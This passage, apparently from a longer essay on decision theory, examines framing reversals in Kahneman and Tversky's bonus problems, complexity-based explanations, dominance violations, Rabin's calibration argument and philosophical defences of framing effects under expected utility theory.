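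The bonus problems would allow a better test, because researchers can change the money amounts without leaving anything out. The test would replace the zero outcomes with 100. People given a bonus of 1,000 would choose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 100 or 900. People given a bonus of 2,000 would choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 100 or 900. The final totals would still match, at 1,500 for the sure option and 1,100 or 1,900 for the gamble.

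Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates still predicts the reversal, though a weaker one. The gamble has 0.85 times the value of the sure gain, compared with 0.77 in the original, and is 0.89 times as bad as the sure loss, compared with 0.84. But every outcome in the first problem is now "gain something" and every outcome in the second is "lose something", so the reversal should largely disappear if the contrast with nothing is its main cause.

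### Valuing a gamble without any risk

In the third account, prospect-theory behaviour is a mistake in valuation. A sure amount needs no calculation, but to value a gamble people have to combine amounts with probabilities, and they may do this badly. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this idea with choices that required the same calculation but involved no risk.

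Participants valued ordinary lotteries, such as a 10 percent chance of $25, and a "mirror" of each lottery, which in this case paid 10 percent of $25 for certain. The mirror is worth exactly $2.50, the lottery's expected value. Because it carries no risk, valuing it at any other amount is an error that risk preferences can't explain.

People nevertheless made the kinds of errors that prospect theory describes. They overvalued mirrors with small percentages and undervalued those with large ones, as if they were distorting probabilities, even though mirrors involve no probabilities. They also appeared loss averse with some mirrors, although nobody could lose money. These distortions were often as strong as those for real lotteries, and people who showed them more for mirrors also showed them more for lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour that theories of risk are meant to explain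 comes from mistakes caused by complexity. He defines complexity as the "difficulty of valuing a disaggregated object" (quoted on Data Colada, a blog on research methods).

Critics soon offered the simpler explanation that many participants had misunderstood the task. Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75 percent of participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants gave very noisy answers, valuing a plainly better option below a worse one five to ten times as often as people in previous studies. The similarity between mirrors and lotteries came from this group, while the other 25 percent mostly valued the mirrors correctly.

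In his reply, Oprea emphasised the second finding, the correlation between each person's errors on mirrors and their departures from expected value on lotteries. The correlation was about as strong among participants who made no errors in training, so confusion about the instructions does not easily explain it.

Both sides can be partly right. The correlation suggests that people use some of the same shortcuts for mirrors and lotteries, but doesn't show that the distortions are equally large. If people who understand the task value mirrors correctly but still depart from expected value with lotteries, risk must cause part of that departure. But many real decisions are at least as confusing as this experiment, so the errors of the other 75 percent may matter outside the laboratory.

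Research also finds that complexity affects ordinary lottery choices. Across about a million decisions in 11,000 choice problems, complexity made choices much noisier and could make people look more risk-averse than they were. It explained more of the estimated errors than the difference in value between the options did.

### What complexity would do to the two problems

Some kinds of error do not produce the reversal. If people avoid options that are hard to value, they will take the sure amount in both problems. If difficulty only makes them choose more randomly, the share of people choosing the sure amount will move towards one half in both problems, but neither majority will switch to the other option.

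A systematic underestimate of uncertain gains and losses would explain the reversal. Suppose people judge an even chance of winning 1,000 to be worth 400, and an even chance of losing 1,000 to be as bad as losing 400. They will take a sure gain of 500 but gamble to avoid a sure loss of 500. Prospect theory makes a similar prediction, but here the person is miscalculating and would presumably want to correct the answer. This explanation requires people to ignore the bonus. If they include it, both problems offer the same even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so the same miscalculation leads to the same choice.

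This explanation does not fit Problems 11 and 12 very well, because most adults can work out half of 1,000. Adding the bonus may be harder, because people have to notice that it matters and combine it with three possible outcomes, and the comparison is much easier if they leave it out. On this view, complexity explains why people ignore the bonus, but not the choices they then make. If arithmetic were the main obstacle, people who are better with numbers should reverse less often, but Millroth and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind.

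A version of the bonus problems with mirrors would separate the two possibilities. One group receives 1,000 and chooses between gaining 490 and gaining half of 1,000. The other receives 2,000 and chooses between losing 490 and losing half of 1,000. Neither group faces any risk, and the better choices are to gain the half and to lose the 490. If errors in valuing the gamble cause the reversal, many people in each group should make the worse choice, gaining the 490 or losing the half. If nearly everyone chooses correctly but people still reverse when a coin toss replaces the half, the cause must have something to do with risk.

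## What the reversal shows about expected utility theory

Expected utility theory can serve as a description of how people choose or as a standard for how they should choose. The opposite majorities in Problems 11 and 12 are direct evidence against it as a description. People's mistakes in arithmetic don't refute arithmetic, and likewise these majorities are evidence against the theory as a standard only if it is reasonable to choose differently when the same prospects are described as gains or as losses.

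Expected utility theory began as a standard for rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman trace it to the logical analysis of games of chance, and they give three reasons why economists also came to use it to describe how people actually choose. First, economists generally think that people pursue their goals effectively, especially when they have incentives and can learn from experience. Second, competition should favour those who choose rationally. Third, the axioms are so appealing that a theory built on them ought to describe people fairly well.

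### Four rules of rational choice

In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman identified four main rules behind the theory. The table lists them from the most disputed to the least.

| Rule | What it requires | Usual argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Ignore any event in which the options have the same outcome | Only one event will happen, so people can compare the options one event at a time |
| Transitivity | Prefer A to C if you prefer A to B and B to C | Someone whose preferences run in a circle would pay for a series of swaps that ends where it began |
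| Dominance | Choose an option that is better in one event and at least as good in all the others | The rejected option has no advantage in any event |
| Invariance | Keep the same preference however someone describes the options | A change of wording does not change what a person gets |

Expected utility theory lets a person ignore an event that has the same outcome under both options. This form of cancellation is the rule behind the independence axiom. The editing step of the same name in prospect theory also drops shared sums of money, such as the bonus, but with most curved utility functions, ignoring a shared sum can change which option ranks higher.

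Tversky and Kahneman argue that giving up cancellation or transitivity, as other theorists had done, does not account for failures of dominance and invariance. They conclude that no single theory can be both an acceptable standard for choice and an accurate description of it, because an acceptable standard must rule out these failures and people's actual choices include them.

Prospect theory is meant only to describe how people choose. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that it must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", including inconsistencies and violations of dominance. The economist Mark Machina thought that predicting violations of dominance made the theory unacceptable even as a description. Tversky and Kahneman answered by showing that people do violate dominance.

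Kahneman and Tversky's argument is strongest where two descriptions clearly present the same choice. Someone could accept invariance and still deny that it applies to the bonus problems, because receiving 2,000 and losing 500 may not be the same as receiving 1,000 and gaining 500. It would help to know whether people who choose as the majorities did ever end up worse off by their own standards.

### A choice that costs money

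In the bonus problems, the sure option and the gamble have the same expected value, so nobody clearly lost by their choice. Tversky and Kahneman therefore gave 150 people two decisions at once, in which the same habits lead to a worse result. Participants read both decisions before answering and assumed both choices would count.

| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | A: gain $240 (84%) | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (16%) |
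| Decision 2 | C: lose $750 (13%) | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000 (87%) |

Most people were cautious about the gain and gambled on the loss. Altogether, 73 percent chose A and D, while only 3 percent chose B and C. Adding up the outcomes gives:

- A and D: a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760
- B and C: a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750

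Choosing B and C together dominates choosing A and D, because it leaves a person $10 better off whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined options, everyone chose the better one. A scaled-down version with real money produced the same pattern of choices as the original.

The same problem can arise within a single decision. In another experiment, the colour of a marble determined the prize, and 90 percent of the marbles were white and paid nothing. The table shows the other colours.

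| Lottery | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, worse | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 1%: lose $15 | 2%: lose $15 |
| Original, better | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |
| Merged, worse | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | | 3%: lose $15 |
| Merged, better | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | | 2%: lose $15 |

All 88 people who saw the original versions chose the better lottery. The merged versions combine colours that pay the same amount, so the odds of each payoff are unchanged. But the worse lottery then has two winning colours and one losing colour, while the better one has one winning colour and two losing colours. Of the 124 people who saw the merged versions, 58 percent chose the worse lottery, although they knew a tenth of them would play for real money.

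People therefore seem to follow dominance when they can see that it applies, and often violate it when they can't. Kalinowski's students, who saw the final sums, also made consistent choices. This pattern supports expected utility theory as a standard for how people should choose, since they act on the rule once they notice it. But it is a problem for the theory as a description of how people do choose, because most decisions don't come with their outcomes already added up.

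Economists often expect incentives, learning or markets to remove such errors. Tversky and Kahneman reply that incentives mainly make people pay attention and think for longer. This reduces careless errors, but not errors that persist under close attention, as optical illusions do. Learning requires quick and accurate feedback, which people rarely get from large, one-off decisions. Markets also sometimes leave errors uncorrected. For example, racetrack bettors underestimate the chance that a favourite will finish second or third by so much that others can profit by betting on those outcomes.

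The bonus problems would be particularly hard to learn from, because a person who meets only one version can choose and see the result of the coin toss without discovering that they would have chosen differently under the other description.

### Expected utility without final wealth

The best defence of expected utility theory is to drop the assumption that outcomes are levels of final wealth and keep the rest of the theory. Ariel Rubinstein points out in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006) that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not require this assumption. Textbooks usually state that people get utility from "money" without specifying whether this means what they own or what they receive.

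Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, likewise distinguish expected utility theory from the models economists build with it. Utility depends on final wealth in one model and on income, meaning the amount a person gains or loses, in another. Economists have long used the income model to study how cautious bidders behave in auctions, and some standard bidding formulas are wrong if utility depends on final wealth.

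With outcomes counted as gains and losses, a person makes both majority choices if

$$u(500) > \tfrac{1}{2}u(1{,}000) \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}u(-1{,}000) > u(-500),$$

where $u(0) = 0$. An S-shaped curve meets both conditions. With an exponent of 0.88, the sure gain has a utility of 237 and the gamble 218. If the curve for losses mirrors the one for gains, the sure loss has a utility of −237 and the gamble −218. This person applies the expectation formula with the stated probabilities and needs no decision weights. Markowitz's own curve for gains and losses had both concave and convex stretches on each side of zero, so its predictions depend on the amounts.

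Other answers that Tversky and Kahneman collected also suggest that people don't judge prospects by their final wealth. The two bonuses in the dollar version of the problems differ by $200, but changing people's initial wealth by that amount made little or no difference to their choices.

Expected utility theory can explain the bonus problems if utility is defined over gains and losses instead of final wealth, but it still can't explain the certainty effect. No utility function fits the majority choices in Problems 3 and 4, whether it measures gains or total wealth, which is why Kahneman and Tversky considered Markowitz's proposal inadequate. Explaining those choices requires something like decision weights.

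### Rabin's calibration argument

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin gave a separate reason to doubt that utility depends on final wealth. He showed that if a concave utility curve explains why people refuse small gambles, it also implies that they will refuse large gambles that almost anyone would accept.

Cox and Sadiraj present a simple version. Suppose someone with more than 100 always refuses an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100. Then at every such level of wealth $w$,

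$$u(w + 110) - u(w) \leq u(w) - u(w - 100).$$

The slope of the curve measures how much utility an extra unit of money adds. Because the curve is concave, the left side is at least 110 times the slope at $w + 110$, and the right side is at most 100 times the slope at $w - 100$. So each time wealth rises by 210, the slope falls to at most 10/11 of what it was.

Set the slope at the person's present wealth to 1. The next 210 they gain adds at most 210 units of utility, the 210 after that adds at most 10/11 as much, and so on. The total can never exceed

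$$210 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \ldots\right) = 210 \times 11 = 2{,}310,$$

however large the prize. In the other direction the slope rises by at least a tenth every 210. A loss of 1,680, which is eight such steps, therefore costs at least $210 \times (1 + 1.1 + \ldots + 1.1^7)$, or about 2,402. The person must refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 or winning any sum at all.

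Kahneman and Tversky remark that most people, across a wide range of wealth, value an even chance of 1,000 at between 300 and 400, which leads to a similar result. Someone who prefers a sure 400 is refusing to stake that 400 on an even chance of ending up 600 better off or 400 worse off. If they do this at every level of wealth, the slope of their utility curve falls by at least a third with each extra 1,000. No prize can then add more than 3,000 units of utility, while a loss of 3,000 lowers utility by at least 4,750 units. This person would refuse to risk 3,000 pounds, a typical month's income for a family in 1979, for an even chance of winning any amount, however large.

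If someone refuses a small bet only up to a certain level of wealth, a large enough prize can tempt them, but it may have to be enormous. In Rubinstein's example, someone refuses an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 whenever their wealth is between zero and $4,000. Expected utility theory then implies that, with $3,000, they would also refuse an even chance of winning $64,000 or losing $100.

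This absurd conclusion does not follow if utility depends on income rather than wealth. The person then faces the same gain and loss at every level of wealth, so we learn nothing more about the utility curve from repeated refusals. Cox and Sadiraj give a utility function for income with which a person would refuse the gamble of winning 110 or losing 100 but accept an even chance of winning 3,412 or losing 1,680.

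Some economists, including Rabin and Thaler, took Rabin's argument to show that a theory with loss aversion should replace expected utility theory. Cox and Sadiraj disagree, because they show that a similar argument applies to cumulative prospect theory, even when every outcome is a gain. Suppose someone always prefers a sure sum to an even chance of 75 less or 110 more. With typical decision weights, they must also prefer a sure 6,000 to an even chance of 4,000 or any larger amount, however large. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) extends Rabin's argument to a broad class of other theories.

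Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether anyone has preferences like these. With the 1992 estimates, a person would start accepting their gamble once the sure sum passed about 200, so the absurd result would not follow.

Rabin's argument and the reversal both count against asset integration. Rabin's argument depends on a concave utility curve and on people refusing small gambles at many levels of wealth, which researchers have to assume or observe. The reversal in the bonus problems contradicts asset integration with only two choices, whatever the shape of the curve. But Rabin's argument would still hold if nobody reversed, because someone who refuses every small gamble may choose the same way under both descriptions.

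### The price of valuing gains and losses

A theory of gains and losses needs a reference point from which to measure them. Cox and Sadiraj propose a third model, in which utility depends on initial wealth and income as separate quantities. Applying the model to Problem 12 still requires deciding whether the bonus is part of initial wealth or income. If it is part of initial wealth, the sure option is a loss of 500. If it is part of income, the sure option is a gain of 1,500, and the model requires the same choice as in Problem 11.

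Rubinstein describes a related difficulty in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*. Someone with $1,000 might refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. The same person, with nothing, might prefer an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a sure $1,000, because the amounts are so close that only the average seems to matter. If someone gives this person $1,000 when they have nothing, and then offers the small gamble, their preferences at the two levels of wealth don't determine whether they will accept it. A theorist has to add a rule to settle the conflict, much as prospect theory needs a rule for when people adapt to a bonus.

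Without such a rule, a dealer could exploit the person by changing how a prospect is described. Suppose the person values gains and losses by a power function with an exponent of 0.88, and owns a gamble that is equally likely to leave them with a total of 1,000 or 2,000.

1. The dealer describes this as 1,000 in hand plus an even chance of winning 1,000, and offers a sure gain of 480 instead. The person accepts and now has 1,480.
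2. The dealer describes the 1,480 as 2,000 minus a sure loss of 520, and offers an even chance of losing 40 or 1,040 instead. The person accepts.

The person now has an even chance of 960 or 1,960 in total, 40 less either way than in the gamble they started with. They would probably notice after a round or two and stop. But if they stop because they compared the totals, they are now choosing by final wealth. Cox and Sadiraj acknowledge that their models allow such cycles.

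The income model can also lead to the dominated choice that cost people $10. With the same exponent and no decision weights, a sure gain of $240 (A) has a higher utility than a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000 (124 against 109), and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 (D) has a higher utility than a sure loss of $750 (−327 against −339). Someone who follows expected utility theory in each decision separately therefore chooses A and D, a combination that violates dominance.

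They could avoid this by adding up the outcomes of both decisions before valuing them. But someone who combines two decisions on the same page has no clear reason to leave out a bonus mentioned in the sentence before. The income model can be used to describe how people choose without explaining why they stop adding at some point, but using it as a standard for how they should choose requires a reason for stopping there.

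### When two outcomes count as the same

One reason may be how people think about outcomes. Rubinstein admits that he is confused about what economists mean by a "consequence", since most people care about events after their own deaths. He suggests that a consequence may be whatever the decision maker considers final in a particular context. Rubinstein and Salant, in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, apply the same idea to objects of choice in general. For example, one person may think of a red triangle as a triangle and another as a red object.

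This is reasonable for a descriptive theory, but a normative theory must limit which differences a person may count. The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences appear circular, but staying at home after turning down mountaineering may be a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Maurice's preferences are consistent if it is rational to care about cowardice.

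By this test, the respondents to Problems 11 and 12 are consistent if it is rational to prefer reaching 1,500 through a gain rather than a loss. Losing money is unpleasant, and a person may reasonably want to avoid that feeling as well as the loss itself.

A small displeasure at losing would be enough to produce the reversal. Suppose losing any sum feels as bad to someone as being $s$ poorer, on top of the money itself. In Problem 12 the sure option always causes this feeling and the gamble causes it only half the time, so gambling saves them $s/2$ on average. Someone with logarithmic utility and savings of 10,000 would otherwise value the sure option about 11 more than the gamble. If $s$ is greater than about 22, they should take the sure gain in Problem 11 and gamble in Problem 12, even though they add the bonus to their wealth and follow the expectation formula.

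For this defence to work, however, the displeasure must come mostly from losing at all, or grow more slowly than the loss. If losing 1,000 felt exactly twice as bad as losing 500, the sure loss and the gamble would cause the same displeasure on average, and the person would take the sure option in both problems.

This was probably not a good reason for the 1979 respondents to reverse, since their 2,000 was imaginary and they had been told about it only one sentence earlier. The same reasoning would also excuse choosing A and D, the dominated pair. B and C always include a $750 loss, while A and D include no loss a quarter of the time. A person who would give up more than $40 to avoid the displeasure of losing could claim that this makes up for being $10 poorer. Few people would want to defend choosing A and D that way after seeing the totals.

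### Equivalences that people fail to see

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce suggested instead that people don't notice that two choices are equivalent. *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments* (1990) lists four principles behind the version of expected utility theory in which people judge the probabilities themselves. They are transitivity, two forms of dominance, and indifference between gambles that give the same outcomes under the same conditions. Luce considers the last of these the least plausible description of real people. He notes that anyone who has taught decision theory knows that students struggle to see all but the simplest of these equivalences.

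Most people can see that if a prize depends on two events both occurring, the order of the events makes no difference, but many other equivalences are harder to recognise. Luce thinks theorists should assume only the equivalences people seem to recognise, and he interprets the Allais paradox as a failure to recognise one of the harder ones.

Luce then replaces some of the rational equivalences with ones that are merely plausible. In his theory, a person who receives two things together values each separately and adds the results. Luce calls this irrational, since a person should combine the risks first, but he has never met anyone who combines the risks to their car and their house before insuring them.

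Applied to the bonus problems, this rule explains why the bonus drops out. Its utility is added to both options, so it cannot affect the comparison. The rule also shows that people may reverse even if they don't care how they reached a total. Take someone with linear utility who gives an even chance a weight of 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss:

| | Bonus | Sure option | Gamble | Total with sure option | Total with gamble |
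|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 11 | 1,000 | 500 | 420 | 1,500 | 1,420 |
| Problem 12 | 2,000 | −500 | −450 | 1,500 | 1,550 |

This person values both sure options, losing 500 from 2,000 and gaining 500 on top of 1,000, at 1,500. Their choice reverses because they value the same gamble at 1,420 under one description and 1,550 under the other. Broome's test does not justify the reversal, because they have no preference between the outcomes that could justify treating them as different.

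Luce questions whether a gain followed by an equal loss always feels the same as no change. So his theory can also represent people who care how they reached a total.

### The case for rational framing effects

Some philosophers reject the assumption that rational people must satisfy invariance. In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) argues that a person can rationally value one outcome differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both describe the same thing.

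Bermúdez's main example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would be cyclical if Agamemnon valued the death the same under both descriptions, but he does not.

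Bermúdez thinks it can be rational for a person's preferences to change with the description when a decision involves several values that the person can't reduce to one. Each description draws attention to a different value and arouses different emotions. He argues that if the situation really has both sides, it is appropriate to respond to both.

Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that Agamemnon knows both descriptions apply to the same outcome. He can therefore think about the outcome itself, which makes it hard to insist that his preferences concern only outcomes as described.

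Sher and McKenzie (2022) offer a different diagnosis in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*. They argue that invariance presupposes complete preferences, meaning that a person can always rank two options or judge them equally good, and they doubt that rationality requires this. For example, Agamemnon may have no overall ranking of his daughter's death and the failure of his expedition. The way these options are described may then influence his choice without contradicting any settled preference.

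Bermúdez does not extend his defence to the classic experiments. Their participants usually fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent, and he observes that they tend to revise their choices when someone points this out. The bonus problems also offer only money, so they lack the kind of conflict his defence relies on, such as having to weigh a duty against a daughter.

Incomplete preferences fit the reversal better than indifference does. A respondent might have no settled view on whether a sure 1,500 is better than an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Unlike indifference, this indecision could persist after a small cut in the sure gain, so the sweetener test described earlier would not rule it out.

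But the indecision would have to be considerable. With the 1992 estimates, the gamble is worth a sure total of 1,374 when people think of gains and 1,592 when they think of losses. Treating both answers as reasonable means accepting that people have no settled preference between the gamble and any sure total in this range, which covers more than a fifth of the distance between the gamble's two outcomes. That might be true of a choice between careers, but it is surprising for a coin toss with stated amounts.

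### Whether the theory can still fail a test

Expected utility theory can accommodate almost anything if a theorist may treat outcomes as different whenever people's choices differ. The table compares three versions of the theory, all of which use the stated probabilities. In the third, outcomes include how a person feels about gaining, losing or missing out.

| What utility depends on | Reversal in Problems 11 and 12 | Certainty effect in Problems 3 and 4 | Dominated pair |
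|---|---|---|---|
| Final wealth | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Gains and losses in each decision | allowed | ruled out | allowed |
| Money and feelings | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The third version allows the certainty effect because winning nothing may feel worse after turning down a sure 3,000. It fits all three results, but it would also have fitted the opposite results if people had reported different feelings. The version with final wealth made the riskiest prediction, so the bonus problems could refute it.

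Broome's requirement restores some content to expected utility theory, since a theorist may add a feeling only if it gives a good reason for a preference. But the axioms don't determine which reasons are good. Two people could agree on every axiom and still disagree about whether it is rational to mind losing 500 of an unexpected 2,000, because that is a question about what matters in life.

Researchers could at least test whether people have the preference this defence requires. They could ask the same respondents to choose between receiving 1,000 and then 500 more, and receiving 2,000 and then giving back 500, and to state how much they would pay for the option they prefer. Both options are riskless and leave a person with 1,500. Respondents who would pay a substantial amount to avoid giving money back may be consistent when they gamble in Problem 12. If a respondent would pay nothing and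 still reverses between the two bonus problems, the difference between a gain and a loss cannot justify the reversal.
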